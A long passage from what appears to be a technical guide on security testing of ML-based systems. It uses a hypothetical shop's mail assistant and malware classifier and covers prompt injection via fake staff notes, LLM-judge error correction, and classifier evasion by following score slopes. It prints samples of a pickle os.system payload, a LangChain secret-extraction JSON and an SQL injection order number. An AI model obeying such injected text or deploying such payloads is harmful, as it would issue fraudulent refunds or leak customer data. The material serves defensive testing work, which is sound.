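The second limitation is worse for files than for pictures. An attacker can append a megabyte of unused data to a program without affecting what it does, though this is a huge change when measured in bytes. Changing just a few bytes can make a harmless program download malware by pointing it at a different server. Stability also doesn't show that the original verdict was right, since a classifier that scored every file as harmless would be perfectly stable.

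Metamorphic testing replaces distance with meaning. The tester picks a change whose proper effect on the output is known, even if the proper output is not. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes such a metamorphic relation as

Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ

where Rᵢ is a relation between two inputs and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between their outputs. If two numbers differ only in sign, for example, their squares must be equal. For the shop's classifier, Rᵢ could be "the second file is the first file compressed again, and does the same thing when opened", and Rₒ "if the classifier blocks the first, it blocks the second". Some relations require the output to change. If a tester replaces the order number in a refund request with another customer's, the assistant should stop offering the refund.

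One relation can serve as the oracle for any number of generated tests, so the method takes little effort. Terragni's group collected 191 relations for language tasks from 1,024 papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on the language models GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for some relations.

The group checked 937 of these violations by hand and found that about 62% were real and the rest were false alarms. If those 937 are typical, the true failure rate is closer to 11% than 18%. A false alarm can occur when a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning of a sentence, or when two differently worded answers are both acceptable. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the group's testing tool, gives false positive rates from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. Repeating a test does not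 filter out false alarms. When the group ran failing tests ten times, 21% of the real failures and 23% of the false alarms recurred every time (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*).

These figures come from tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, so they don't predict the false alarm rate for malware. That rate may be lower, because a tester can run the altered file in a sandbox, an isolated environment for watching suspicious programs, and check that it still encrypts files. A file that was malicious before the change and still does the same thing is still malicious, so the tester can label it reliably without a general definition of malice. A tester who skips the sandbox may count a broken, harmless file as a successful evasion.

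The main errors the method fails to detect are consistent ones. If the classifier misses both the original ransomware and the altered copy, the two verdicts agree, so the relation holds.

### Comparing models with one another

A tester can also give the same input to several systems built for the same job. If f₁ and f₂ are two classifiers that must answer the same question,

f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x) ⇒ at least one of them is wrong about x

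Software testers used this technique, called differential testing, long before machine learning became common. It would suit the shop's mail parser. If two parsers disagree about where an attachment begins, an attacker may be able to hide a file from one of them, and the tester can often use the published email standard to determine which is right. If two malware classifiers disagree about a file, the tester learns only that an analyst should examine it.

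Agreement is harder to interpret because, as Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) warn in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, several implementations can contain the same errors. Trained models are especially prone to this because they often learn from overlapping data. Two classifiers that took their labels from the same antivirus programs, for example, probably inherited the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem among language models that judge whether an output is harmful. For several kinds of request, the models agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong by human judgement. Comparing models is therefore a good way to find suspicious files, but their agreement is weak evidence that a file is safe.

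### Rules on what the assistant does

Instead of asking whether the language model understood an email correctly, the shop can restrict what the assistant does in response. The refund cap is a rule of this kind. For every order o without an employee's approval for more,

Σ amount(r) ≤ $200, summed over all refunds r on order o

A short program can check this requirement against the payment log, and two people who run it on the same log will get the same answer. The program will not catch a $150 refund that nobody was owed.

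"No refund caused by text from an outsider" sounds equally firm, but taken literally it would forbid every refund, because the assistant acts only when a customer writes. The tester has to say what "caused" means. One way is to take a message m that does not justify a refund, add a planted text a, such as a fake note from the returns department, and compare the two. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, a single pair of runs proves little, so the requirement has to be about rates:

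P(refund requested | m + a) − P(refund requested | m) ≤ δ

The shop chooses δ according to the losses it can accept. This requirement covers only the planted texts that testers thought of, and it works only for text that should not affect the assistant's behaviour. "My vase arrived broken" should affect it, whether or not the claim is true, and a person has to decide which texts should and which should not.

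A stricter rule avoids the comparison. The shop could require every refund to have an earlier supporting record that outsiders cannot create, such as a warehouse scan of the returned goods. A program could check this exactly. But the shop would have to stop refunding broken vases on the customer's word, and it may decide that a requirement that is easy to test isn't worth that.

### When a failure counts as an attack

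Allahbakhsh and colleagues build their whole testing method around such rules about outcomes. They count an attack as a penetration only if it is feasible and violates an operational objective. Testers must write these objectives down before they begin. "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague to test. A usable objective for their security team's assistant is that it must not downgrade or close a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation.

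To separate an attack from an ordinary error, testers first run the system without the attacker's text and confirm that it behaves properly. They then add the text and repeat the run many times, recording the model version, settings, retrieved documents and every tool call. If the system behaves incorrectly but nobody can show how an attacker could feasibly cause the failure, they refer it to quality assurance. If the attacker's text changes the behaviour without violating an objective, they record a "behavioral susceptibility", which may justify closer monitoring.

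This works fairly well for prompt injection. Suppose the mail assistant wrongly requests a refund for 2 of 100 plain messages, and for 30 of the same 100 when they contain a fake staff note. The note clearly has an effect. About two of the 30 refunds would probably have happened anyway, and the tester can't tell which, but the security finding does not depend on knowing which.

The distinction between an error and an attack is weaker for the malware classifier. Suppose it scores one unaltered ransomware file as harmless. If the supplier comes across that file during routine testing, it is an ordinary error. If the ransomware gang tries thousands of its own files on a similar classifier, finds this one and emails it to the shop, it is an attack. The file, the weights and the score are identical in both cases, and a baseline run would show no difference. The gang's email can still count as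 penetration under the definition, because choosing the file is a feasible path under the threat model. But the two cases then differ in who picked the input, which testers can't determine by examining the model. They should therefore treat any error that an attacker has the resources to find as a security problem.

A customer who lies about a broken vase to get a refund is another hard case. If the objective is "refund only customers who are owed money", the lie is a feasible path to violating it and counts as penetration, even though a human clerk might also have paid. If the objective is "refund only when the shop's policy allows it on the available information", the assistant met the objective. The threat model and the behaviour are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how the objective is worded. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that objectives depend on context and are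 partly normative, and they list specifying them as an unsolved problem.

The proposal therefore only moves the oracle problem from the model to the business. This is still an improvement, because a tester who makes up the order, the damage and the email knows whether the refund was owed, which the tester could not tell from an outsider's real message alone.

### Language models as judges

Some requirements concern what a reply means. The shop may want its assistant never to promise compensation that its policy does not allow, and no list of forbidden phrases will catch every way to make a promise. People can read a few hundred replies, but security tests may produce many thousands. Testers therefore often give the policy and the transcript to another language model and ask it for a verdict. With t for the transcript and π for the policy, the requirement is

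J(t, π) = 0

where the judge J returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The blind spot is every violation that the judge fails to recognise.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable runs it doesn't flag. A judge can agree with human raters most of the time and still have low sensitivity. If only 3 runs in 100 break the policy, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 97% of the time, but its sensitivity is zero.

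Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, looked for missed failures in an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated pass/fail check flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The main causes were the check and the scoring scheme, rather than the judge that scored the conversations. The check failed a conversation only when the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule, and it did not use the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in confirming the order or tracking the shopping cart, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice", because the scoring scheme offered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. A better judge alone would not have fixed this. A tester has to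 give the judge a category for each requirement and make sure that a flag fails the test.

The amount of text the judge reads at once also matters. The judge was better at detecting faults that showed in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that depended on earlier turns. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asks the agent to confirm the order. The final reply may be polite and fluent, and the danger is clear only from the earlier turns. Similarly, a judge that reads the shop's replies one at a time could approve two $150 refunds on the same order.

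Attacks make judging harder because they can produce outputs unlike those on which developers validated the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on attacked models' outputs and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance on average. The labels covered only outputs that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded the easy refusals, so the judges would probably do better across all runs. The result is still serious because testers count flagged outputs as successful attacks.

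An attack can also appear to succeed because of a judge's false alarms, without causing any harm. Best-of-N, for example, sends many slightly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any output. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, independently each time. After 100 harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate by the judge's count and the lowest after correction for false flags. The shop's judge is also at risk because it reads text that an attacker may have written. The same paper cites work in which optimised attacks made judges pass every harmful output.

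### Correcting the judge's count

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true violation rate from the flagged rate. Let θ be the true rate, p the share of runs flagged, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge flags a share s of the violations and a share 1 − c of the acceptable runs, so, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out,

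p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. Suppose the shop's judge flags 5% of runs and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The estimate is

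θ = (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88 ≈ 3.4%

In 1,000 runs, this means about 34 real violations. The judge catches 31 of them, misses 3, and wrongly flags 19 of the 966 acceptable runs, for a total of 50 flags. Almost two in five flags are false, even though the judge is right about 98% of acceptable runs, because acceptable runs are far more common than violations. With these error rates, the raw count of flags overstates the number of violations when the true violation rate is below about 17% and understates it above that.

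When violations are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. At 99% the estimate would be 4.5%, and at 96% only 1.2%. Testers measure the specificity on a calibration set, a sample of runs that people label and the judge also scores. In a sample of 100 acceptable runs, the difference between 98% and 96% is two extra false flags, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set.

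*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, s + c − 1, is close to zero, as it is for a judge that does little better than guessing. If a judge is right 54% of the time on a sample split evenly between violations and acceptable runs, the denominator is 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by more than twelve points.

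The formula also cannot correct for a check that never flags anything. When p = 0, the estimate is zero or negative however many defects exist, as Zhang and colleagues point out about their batch with 23 confirmed defects. Only independent evidence, such as human review, can show what the check missed.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set and the test. The share of violations can differ between the two, so testers can collect extra violations for people to label. But a judge calibrated on ordinary customer mail may have quite different error rates on replies to an attacker. The calibration set should include outputs from the attacks under test, and testers should renew it when the assistant's model changes.

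Even then, the correction only recovers the labels that humans would have given. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had overlooked a genuine defect.

### Checking tool calls directly

When a requirement concerns an action, a program that reads the tool calls provides stronger evidence than a judge. The agent's software already records the order, amount and card for each refund request. A program that compares these fields with the rule always gives the same answer for the same record, regardless of the wording of any email. If the program and the log are correct, the program's sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, so the flagged rate needs no correction. A programmer can fix any mistake in the program.

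The shop should record what the model requested as well as what the permission layer allowed. If an attacker gets the model to request a $900 refund and the permission layer blocks it, the shop loses nothing, but the attack on the model still worked. A tester who looked only at completed payments would miss the attack, and the attacker might next get the model to request $190, which the permission layer might allow.

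Zhang and colleagues point to τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents that compares the final state of a database with the intended one instead of using a judge. They add that such a check can't diagnose where the behaviour went wrong. It also misses harm that leaves no trace in the data, such as the assistant promising a customer $500 in a reply without ever calling the refund tool.

### Five requirements for the mail assistant

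The shop might begin with the requirements below. "Exactly" refers to the verdict on the runs that testers actually carry out.

| Requirement | How to check it | Checked exactly? | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds on one order total at most $200 unless an employee approved more, and go only to the card used for payment | Add up the refunds in the payment log and compare the cards | Yes | Smaller refunds that nobody was owed |
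| No reply contains an address stored only for other customers | Search each reply for the stored addresses | Yes, for exact copies | Misspelled or paraphrased addresses |
| If the classifier blocks a malicious file, it also blocks copies made by a fixed list of changes that preserve the file's behaviour | Run each copy in a sandbox, then compare the verdicts | Partly: the verdicts, but not always the behaviour | Files it missed from the start, and changes not on the list |
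| Adding a fake staff note to a message raises the chance of a refund request by at most one percentage point | Run each message many times with and without the note, and count the requests | No, only estimated as a rate | Notes that testers did not think of, and plain lies |
| No reply promises compensation that the shop's policy does not allow | Have a judge score the replies, and correct its count with human labels | No | Violations that judge and labellers both miss |

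The refund requirement is the strongest of the five because it doesn't depend on the language model behaving well. The permission layer can enforce the rule as well as test it, so the rule could hold even if an attacker controlled every word the model wrote. The address requirement could have been a question for a judge ("does this reply reveal personal data?"). The narrower wording covers less, but anyone can repeat the check, and the shop could still use a judge to look for paraphrases.

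The limit of one percentage point for fake staff notes is a business decision, so testing cannot determine it. A shop that receives ten such messages a year could accept a higher limit, while one whose customers share working tricks on a forum would need a lower one. If the shop writes only that the assistant "must resist prompt injection", a tester who sees one attack succeed in 500 attempts cannot tell whether the assistant passed.

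## Testing the ordinary code around the model

Testers can check the $200 refund cap without running the model, because the permission layer enforces it. They write a program that sends the layer thousands of random sequences of refund requests and adds up the money the shop pays out on each order. Any total above $200 without an employee's approval is a failure.

Suppose the shop's programmer has fixed the earlier mistake, so the code now checks the total refunded on the order. A random sequence might include a refund of −$150. If the permission layer lowers that total by $150 but the payment provider ignores the request, a customer who has already received $200 can collect another $150. Two requests for $150 that arrive at the same moment may also both pass, because the code reads the total for each before recording the other. The usual fix for this race condition is to lock the order while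 the code handles one refund.

Fuzzing works on the mail parser as it does on any program that reads untrusted files. A greybox fuzzer records which parts of the code each malformed message reaches, keeps the messages that reach new code, and alters them further. The method is the same whether a person or a language model reads the parser's output.

### Going around the model

Bruce Schneier predicts in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security) that most attacks on systems with learned components will target the conventional software around the model. Researchers have put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as a speed limit. An intruder on the computer that runs the classifier could instead swap the two labels, and the software would not detect the change. In the shop's case, an intruder could raise the score at which the assistant blocks an attachment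 with one edit to a settings file.

Schneier compares this with cryptography. Academics have broken many ciphers, but attackers mostly bypass encryption because the programs, computers and people around it are easier targets. By the same reasoning, a thief who wants the shop's classifier would do better to copy the weights from a badly secured server than to reconstruct them from thousands of queries.

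Schneier also concedes that machine learning is far less mathematically sound than cryptography, which limits the comparison. He adds that attacking a model through its normal inputs is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, and may scale better. These concessions matter a great deal for the mail assistant, because an attack on its language model takes only one email. A dishonest customer will probably try to manipulate the model, while someone after the weights or the whole customer database has more reason to look for a flaw in the code. Schneier's argument therefore supports testing the code thoroughly but gives little reason to test the model less.

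### Model files that run code

Before the classifier can score anything, a conventional program, the model loader, has to read its weights from a file. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. One instruction imports a function by name and another calls it. An honest file uses them to call a function that reassembles an array of numbers. A hostile file can use them like this, in simplified form:

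```
import  os.system
push    "copy-customer-database"
call
```

The function `os.system` runs any command passed to it, so the loader runs the attacker's command while opening the file. A tester who loads the classifier to measure its accuracy therefore runs the attack before taking any measurements.

Safetensors files contain no executable instructions. As Grzelak, Olive and Pande explain in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper on Google's practice, they store only weights and metadata, such as the name and shape of each array. The program that runs the model is separate, ordinary code that people can review. The loader can still contain mistakes, such as mishandling a false array size, so it needs fuzzing like any other parser.

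PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a setting called `weights_only=True` that is meant to make pickle files safer by restricting what they can do as they load. The library's documentation treated this setting as safe, according to the advisory text in CERT.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025). But *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a model file could run an attacker's commands even with the setting on. It classes the cause as deserialisation of untrusted data and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0.

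A second flaw in the same setting became public in January 2026. *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, attributes it to missing checks. The loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and it did not verify that an array's declared size matched the data in the file. A crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it.

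File scanners offer some protection. A typical pickle scanner reads the instructions without executing them and flags imports of dangerous functions, so it would catch the example above. It can miss a less familiar function that has the same effect, since nobody can list every dangerous function in every library. It can also misread an oddly built file that the real loader accepts. A scanner that looks for forbidden imports would also miss an exploit of the January flaw, because the restricted loader already refuses functions outside an approved list and the exploit has to work without them.

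Such a scanner also cannot detect a backdoor, because the weights of a backdoored classifier are ordinary numbers. A signature can confirm who supplied the file, but not that its contents are harmless. If the supplier offers only pickle, the shop can open the file on an isolated machine with no network access, save the weights as Safetensors, and install only the converted copy. The conversion removes the instructions in the pickle file but leaves any backdoor in the weights.

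### Inference servers and agent frameworks

An inference server is a program that keeps a model in memory and answers requests for its output. Yang and colleagues observe that small teams with little security experience often run popular servers such as Ollama and vLLM and leave them open to the internet. If a server requires no password, strangers can use its expensive processors and steal or tamper with its models. If a web server accidentally exposes a settings file, they may find the keys to a company's paid AI services. A penetration tester finds both flaws in the usual way, by connecting from outside and trying to exploit them.

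Automated scanners usually identify a program by comparing its responses with a database of known software, but Yang and colleagues found that the mainstream databases largely lack entries for AI software. Scanners then check whether the program's version falls in a range with known flaws. This check fails for llama.cpp, another inference server, which labels its releases in the form b7824. A clean scan may only mean that the scanner did not identify the server, so the shop should keep its own list of the software it runs.

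Agent frameworks are libraries that supply the code between a model and its tools. A serious flaw in one of them, LangChain, appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE) in December 2025, as MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025). LangChain can turn its objects into text for storage and rebuild them later. It marks its own objects with the key `lc`, but the functions that wrote the text did not escape ordinary data containing the same key. Suppose an attacker got this into the data:

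```
{"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]}
```

When LangChain read the text back, it mistook attacker-supplied data for one of its own objects and, under its old default settings, replaced it with the real key from the server's environment. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), the data most commonly got in through fields of a language model's response, which an attacker can control by prompt injection. An email read by the model could therefore exploit the flaw, even though the vulnerable code never handles email directly.

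The developers fixed the escaping in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. They also stopped LangChain from loading secrets automatically, limited which kinds of object it rebuilds by default, and blocked templates that can run code. The security company Cyata found the flaw by asking where untrusted content becomes text, where a program reads that text back, and what an attacker could gain from it. These are standard questions for reviewing conventional code, but the flaw had survived for two and a half years. One likely reason is that programmers did not think of a model's response as something an outsider could write.

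### Following an order number to the database

The safest assumption is that an attacker may have written any output of the model. Suppose the shop gives its language model a tool, `find_order`, for looking up late parcels. A value might then travel like this:

1. A customer's email gives the order number as `x' OR '1'='1`.
2. The language model copies it into a request to use `find_order`.
3. The agent's code reads the request and calls the `find_order` function.
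4. The function pastes the value into an SQL query, and the database returns every order.

This is the same SQL injection as before, except that the input passes through the assistant first. A programmer who protected the subject line may have left this value unprotected because it seems to come from the shop's own software.

Data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, is static analysis that looks for such paths. A tool marks values from an untrusted source, follows them through the code, and reports any path that reaches a sensitive operation (a sink) without passing a suitable safeguard. According to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), language models may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. The database call is already a familiar sink, but the tester may need to add the model's output to the tool's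 list of sources. A path that reaches a sink is not necessarily a flaw. The analyser in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) searches TypeScript programs for 115 sensitive function names and aliases, but reports a path only after confirming that untrusted data reaches the function and that an attacker could exploit it.

The analysis cannot follow the value through step 2, because no line of code describes how the email affects the model's output. A tester could try to predict that effect. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tested this approach by giving GPT-5.5 the source code, prompt template, model output and sink, and asking whether particular input text would reach the sink. About 69% of the paths it reported were real, but it found only 39% of the real ones. The test was small, with 22 vulnerable files, but missing most of the real paths is a poor result for a security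 tool. Treating all model output as hostile makes the prediction unnecessary. It will produce some false alarms, but these take little work to deal with if the remedy is a parameterised query.

The code can also validate the value before using it. If every order number is a letter followed by four digits, `find_order` can reject anything else. Grzelak and colleagues point out that developers can test such a filter separately from the model, with predictable unit tests. Validation is less useful for free text. The name O'Brien contains a legitimate apostrophe, so a name field still needs the parameterised query.

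The tester fuzzes `find_order` by calling it directly with thousands of generated values. Sending them through the language model would be slower and would test the code less well, because the model might refuse a hostile string or clean it up before passing it on. The function would then look safe, even though a different model or a better-worded email could get the string through intact. Some flaws appear only when several tools run in sequence, such as when one saves a file name and another later puts it into a command. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies greybox fuzzing to such workflows.

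A perfectly formed value can still do harm. An email might persuade the model to look up order A1043, which belongs to somebody else. The format is right and the query is parameterised, so the checks so far would all pass. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents an auditing tool that looks for this kind of indirect influence on an agent's actions as well as for copied content. The shop can prevent this particular leak with an ordinary access check:

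```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ? AND customer = ?
```

The second value must come from conventional code that has verified the customer's identity, never from the model. The sender's address alone is not enough to verify the customer, because anyone can forge it.

### AI-assisted bug hunting in 2026

Language models have become very good at finding flaws in conventional code. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). They suit this work partly because testers can often check the results easily. If a model flags a possible flaw in `find_order`, it can write an input that should return another customer's order, and the tester only has to run it.

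*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 recorded vulnerabilities for 2026 by 13 November. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Many of these flaws may have been in the code for years, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software has become worse.

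Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and credited language models for the high rate of discovery (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). That was more than it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year, when the total was 1,261. It fixed another 1,093 in November, compared with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Each batch also creates work for customers, who often have to test updates before installing them.

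Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. VulnCheck says this share has stayed stable, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities rises as the total grows. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The researchers also found that attackers are getting better at using AI to study published patches and attack systems that have not yet installed them.

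Repairs have lagged furthest behind discoveries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software. The ledger's 2 November update listed 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked "fixed", according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since early September.

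VulnCheck's description of this as a "staggering failure" is too harsh, because no human had reviewed many of the findings, and maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported. In October, Anthropic said its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. The ledger may be incomplete for open-source software too, since VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Still, 15 recorded fixes in two months suggest that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them.

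The reports also vary in quality. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes GitHub's Madison Ficorilli as saying that AI reports were mostly inaccurate in early 2026 and have been mostly valid since, but that the remaining bad ones are harder to spot. The models may find different flaws in the same code on different runs. The shop can use an AI scanner on its parser and tools, but it should ask for a reproducible failure with each report and shouldn't treat a clean scan as proof that the code is safe.

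### Why a code fix can last

Once a tester confirms a flaw in `find_order`, a programmer can trace it to the line that builds the query and parameterise the query. This removes the cause, as it did for the subject line, without changing the parser or the refund rules. The fix will still work if the shop later rents a different model, or if an attacker finds a new way to make the current one pass on hostile text. The tester can keep the hostile order numbers as a regression test.

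Such a repair removes one flaw, but similar ones may remain nearby. PyTorch's restricted loader needed a second fix nine months after the first became public. LangChain's JavaScript version had the same escaping mistake as the Python one, as OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) records, and needed its own repair. After fixing `find_order`, the shop's programmer should therefore search the rest of the code for queries built the same way. Users of a library also have to install the repaired version, and until they do, the published patch may help attackers more than it helps them.

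## Searching for inputs that make the model fail

A tester can try hostile order numbers on `find_order` because the attack is well known. Fuzzing also finds failures that nobody anticipated. Such a search is even more necessary for the learned components than for the code, since nobody can list in advance the files or emails they will get wrong. But fuzzing is efficient mostly because branches and crashes guide the search, and a model has few meaningful branches or crashes.

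### How a fuzzer searches the parser

The greybox fuzzer for the mail parser uses code coverage as its guide, in a short loop:

1. Pick a message from a pool, which at first holds a few ordinary emails.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a line or repeating a block.
3. Run the parser on the result and record which branches it takes, meaning which way it goes at each "if" in the code.
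4. If the message reached a branch that no earlier message reached, add it to the pool.
5. If the parser crashed, stop and save the message for a programmer.

Step 4 makes the search fast. Suppose the parser has special code for attachments that begin with a certain four-byte marker, and it checks the bytes one at a time. Random guessing would take about 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, tries to match the marker. The fuzzer keeps the first message that matches one byte, because it got one branch further, and then searches for the next byte. Matching all four bytes this way takes about 4 × 256, or roughly a thousand, tries at the right position.

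Code coverage and crashes don't help a fuzzer find the classifier's mistakes. The classifier multiplies and adds the same weights in much the same order whatever the file contains, so the first file already runs nearly all of its code. When it is wrong, it still returns a score as usual instead of crashing. A tester therefore has to replace most of the fuzzing loop.

| Step | Mail parser | Malware classifier | Language model |
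|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | An ordinary email | A malicious file that the classifier blocks | An email with a planted text |
| Change | Flip, delete or repeat parts | Alter the file but keep it working | Reword the planted text |
| Feedback | New branches | The score | A rating of how close the attempt came |
| Keep | Messages that reach new code | Files with lower scores | Texts with higher ratings |
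| Failure | A crash | A working malicious file below the threshold | An action or reply that breaks a stated requirement |

The last row comes from the requirements written earlier. Researchers took longer to settle on what feedback to use, because many of them first tried to find a substitute for branches.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network consists of neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into one number and pass it on. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold. For a test set T, a threshold t and a network with N neurons,

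NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for some x in T) / N

*DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage as a much better measure of thoroughness than counting executed lines of code. The full test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure could at least distinguish between networks and test sets. However, a test set from the malware collections Contagio and VirusTotal covered 100%. A tester who set a coverage target for the shop's classifier might have met it before altering a single file. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons.

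In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether tests with higher coverage find more defects. They used six networks that classify images and two that steer a car. They started from sets of 100 images and ran two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image until the network gets it wrong. To raise coverage, they added to each attack a term that rewarded activating more neurons, and varied its weight. This produced 2,095 test suites. They counted each altered image that fooled the network as a detected defect.

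They then correlated coverage with the share of successful attacks for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, giving 64 correlations. Only two were strong and positive, and both came from the same small network under the same attack. Another 33 were negative. As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images.

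Part of that fall may come from the design, since an attack that must also activate more neurons has less freedom to fool the network. But a tester who aimed for coverage would face the same trade-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues don't call the measure useless, and point out that researchers also doubt whether code coverage predicts defects in ordinary software. That doubt mostly doesn't apply to fuzzers, because they use branches to guide the search and count a failure only when the program crashes.

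Later work has mostly confirmed the result. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated a similar earlier study on four datasets and nine models, and found that attacks using the model's slopes (explained below) uncovered more defects than coverage-driven ones. Retraining on examples that raised coverage helped no more than retraining on examples that left it unchanged. However, the coverage-driven tools found failures that retraining on the other attacks' examples did not repair, so they may be worth running as a supplement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a likely explanation for the early successes: the tools were searching for hostile inputs anyway, and coverage contributed little.

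*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) found that older measures respond more to the number of inputs than to their variety, and proposed a new one based on how much neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that the new measure can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give one neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more inputs with outputs +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although no test has been removed. The measure's proponents ignore tests that lower the value, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by as much as 10.42% in one experiment. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide an automatic search. They also mention a measure of the variety of the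 inputs themselves, which ignores the neurons and correlates strongly with finding faults.

High coverage also doesn't show that the test inputs are valid. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports that invalid test inputs covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. With malware, a corrupted file that no longer runs may raise coverage as much as working ransomware.

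### Following the slope of the score

The classifier's own score gives much better feedback. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a file by a weight and adds up the results:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose there are 1,000 features, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the assistant blocks files that score above 0.5. A ransomware file scores 1.2. The attacker lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change moves the score by only 0.001, but they all push the same way:

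1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

The score falls to 0.2 and the assistant lets the file through. If a fuzzer shifted every feature by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

Each weight is small and may be reasonable on its own, but a thousand small effects add up to an error. This is one reason a programmer can't repair the classifier the way they would repair `find_order`.

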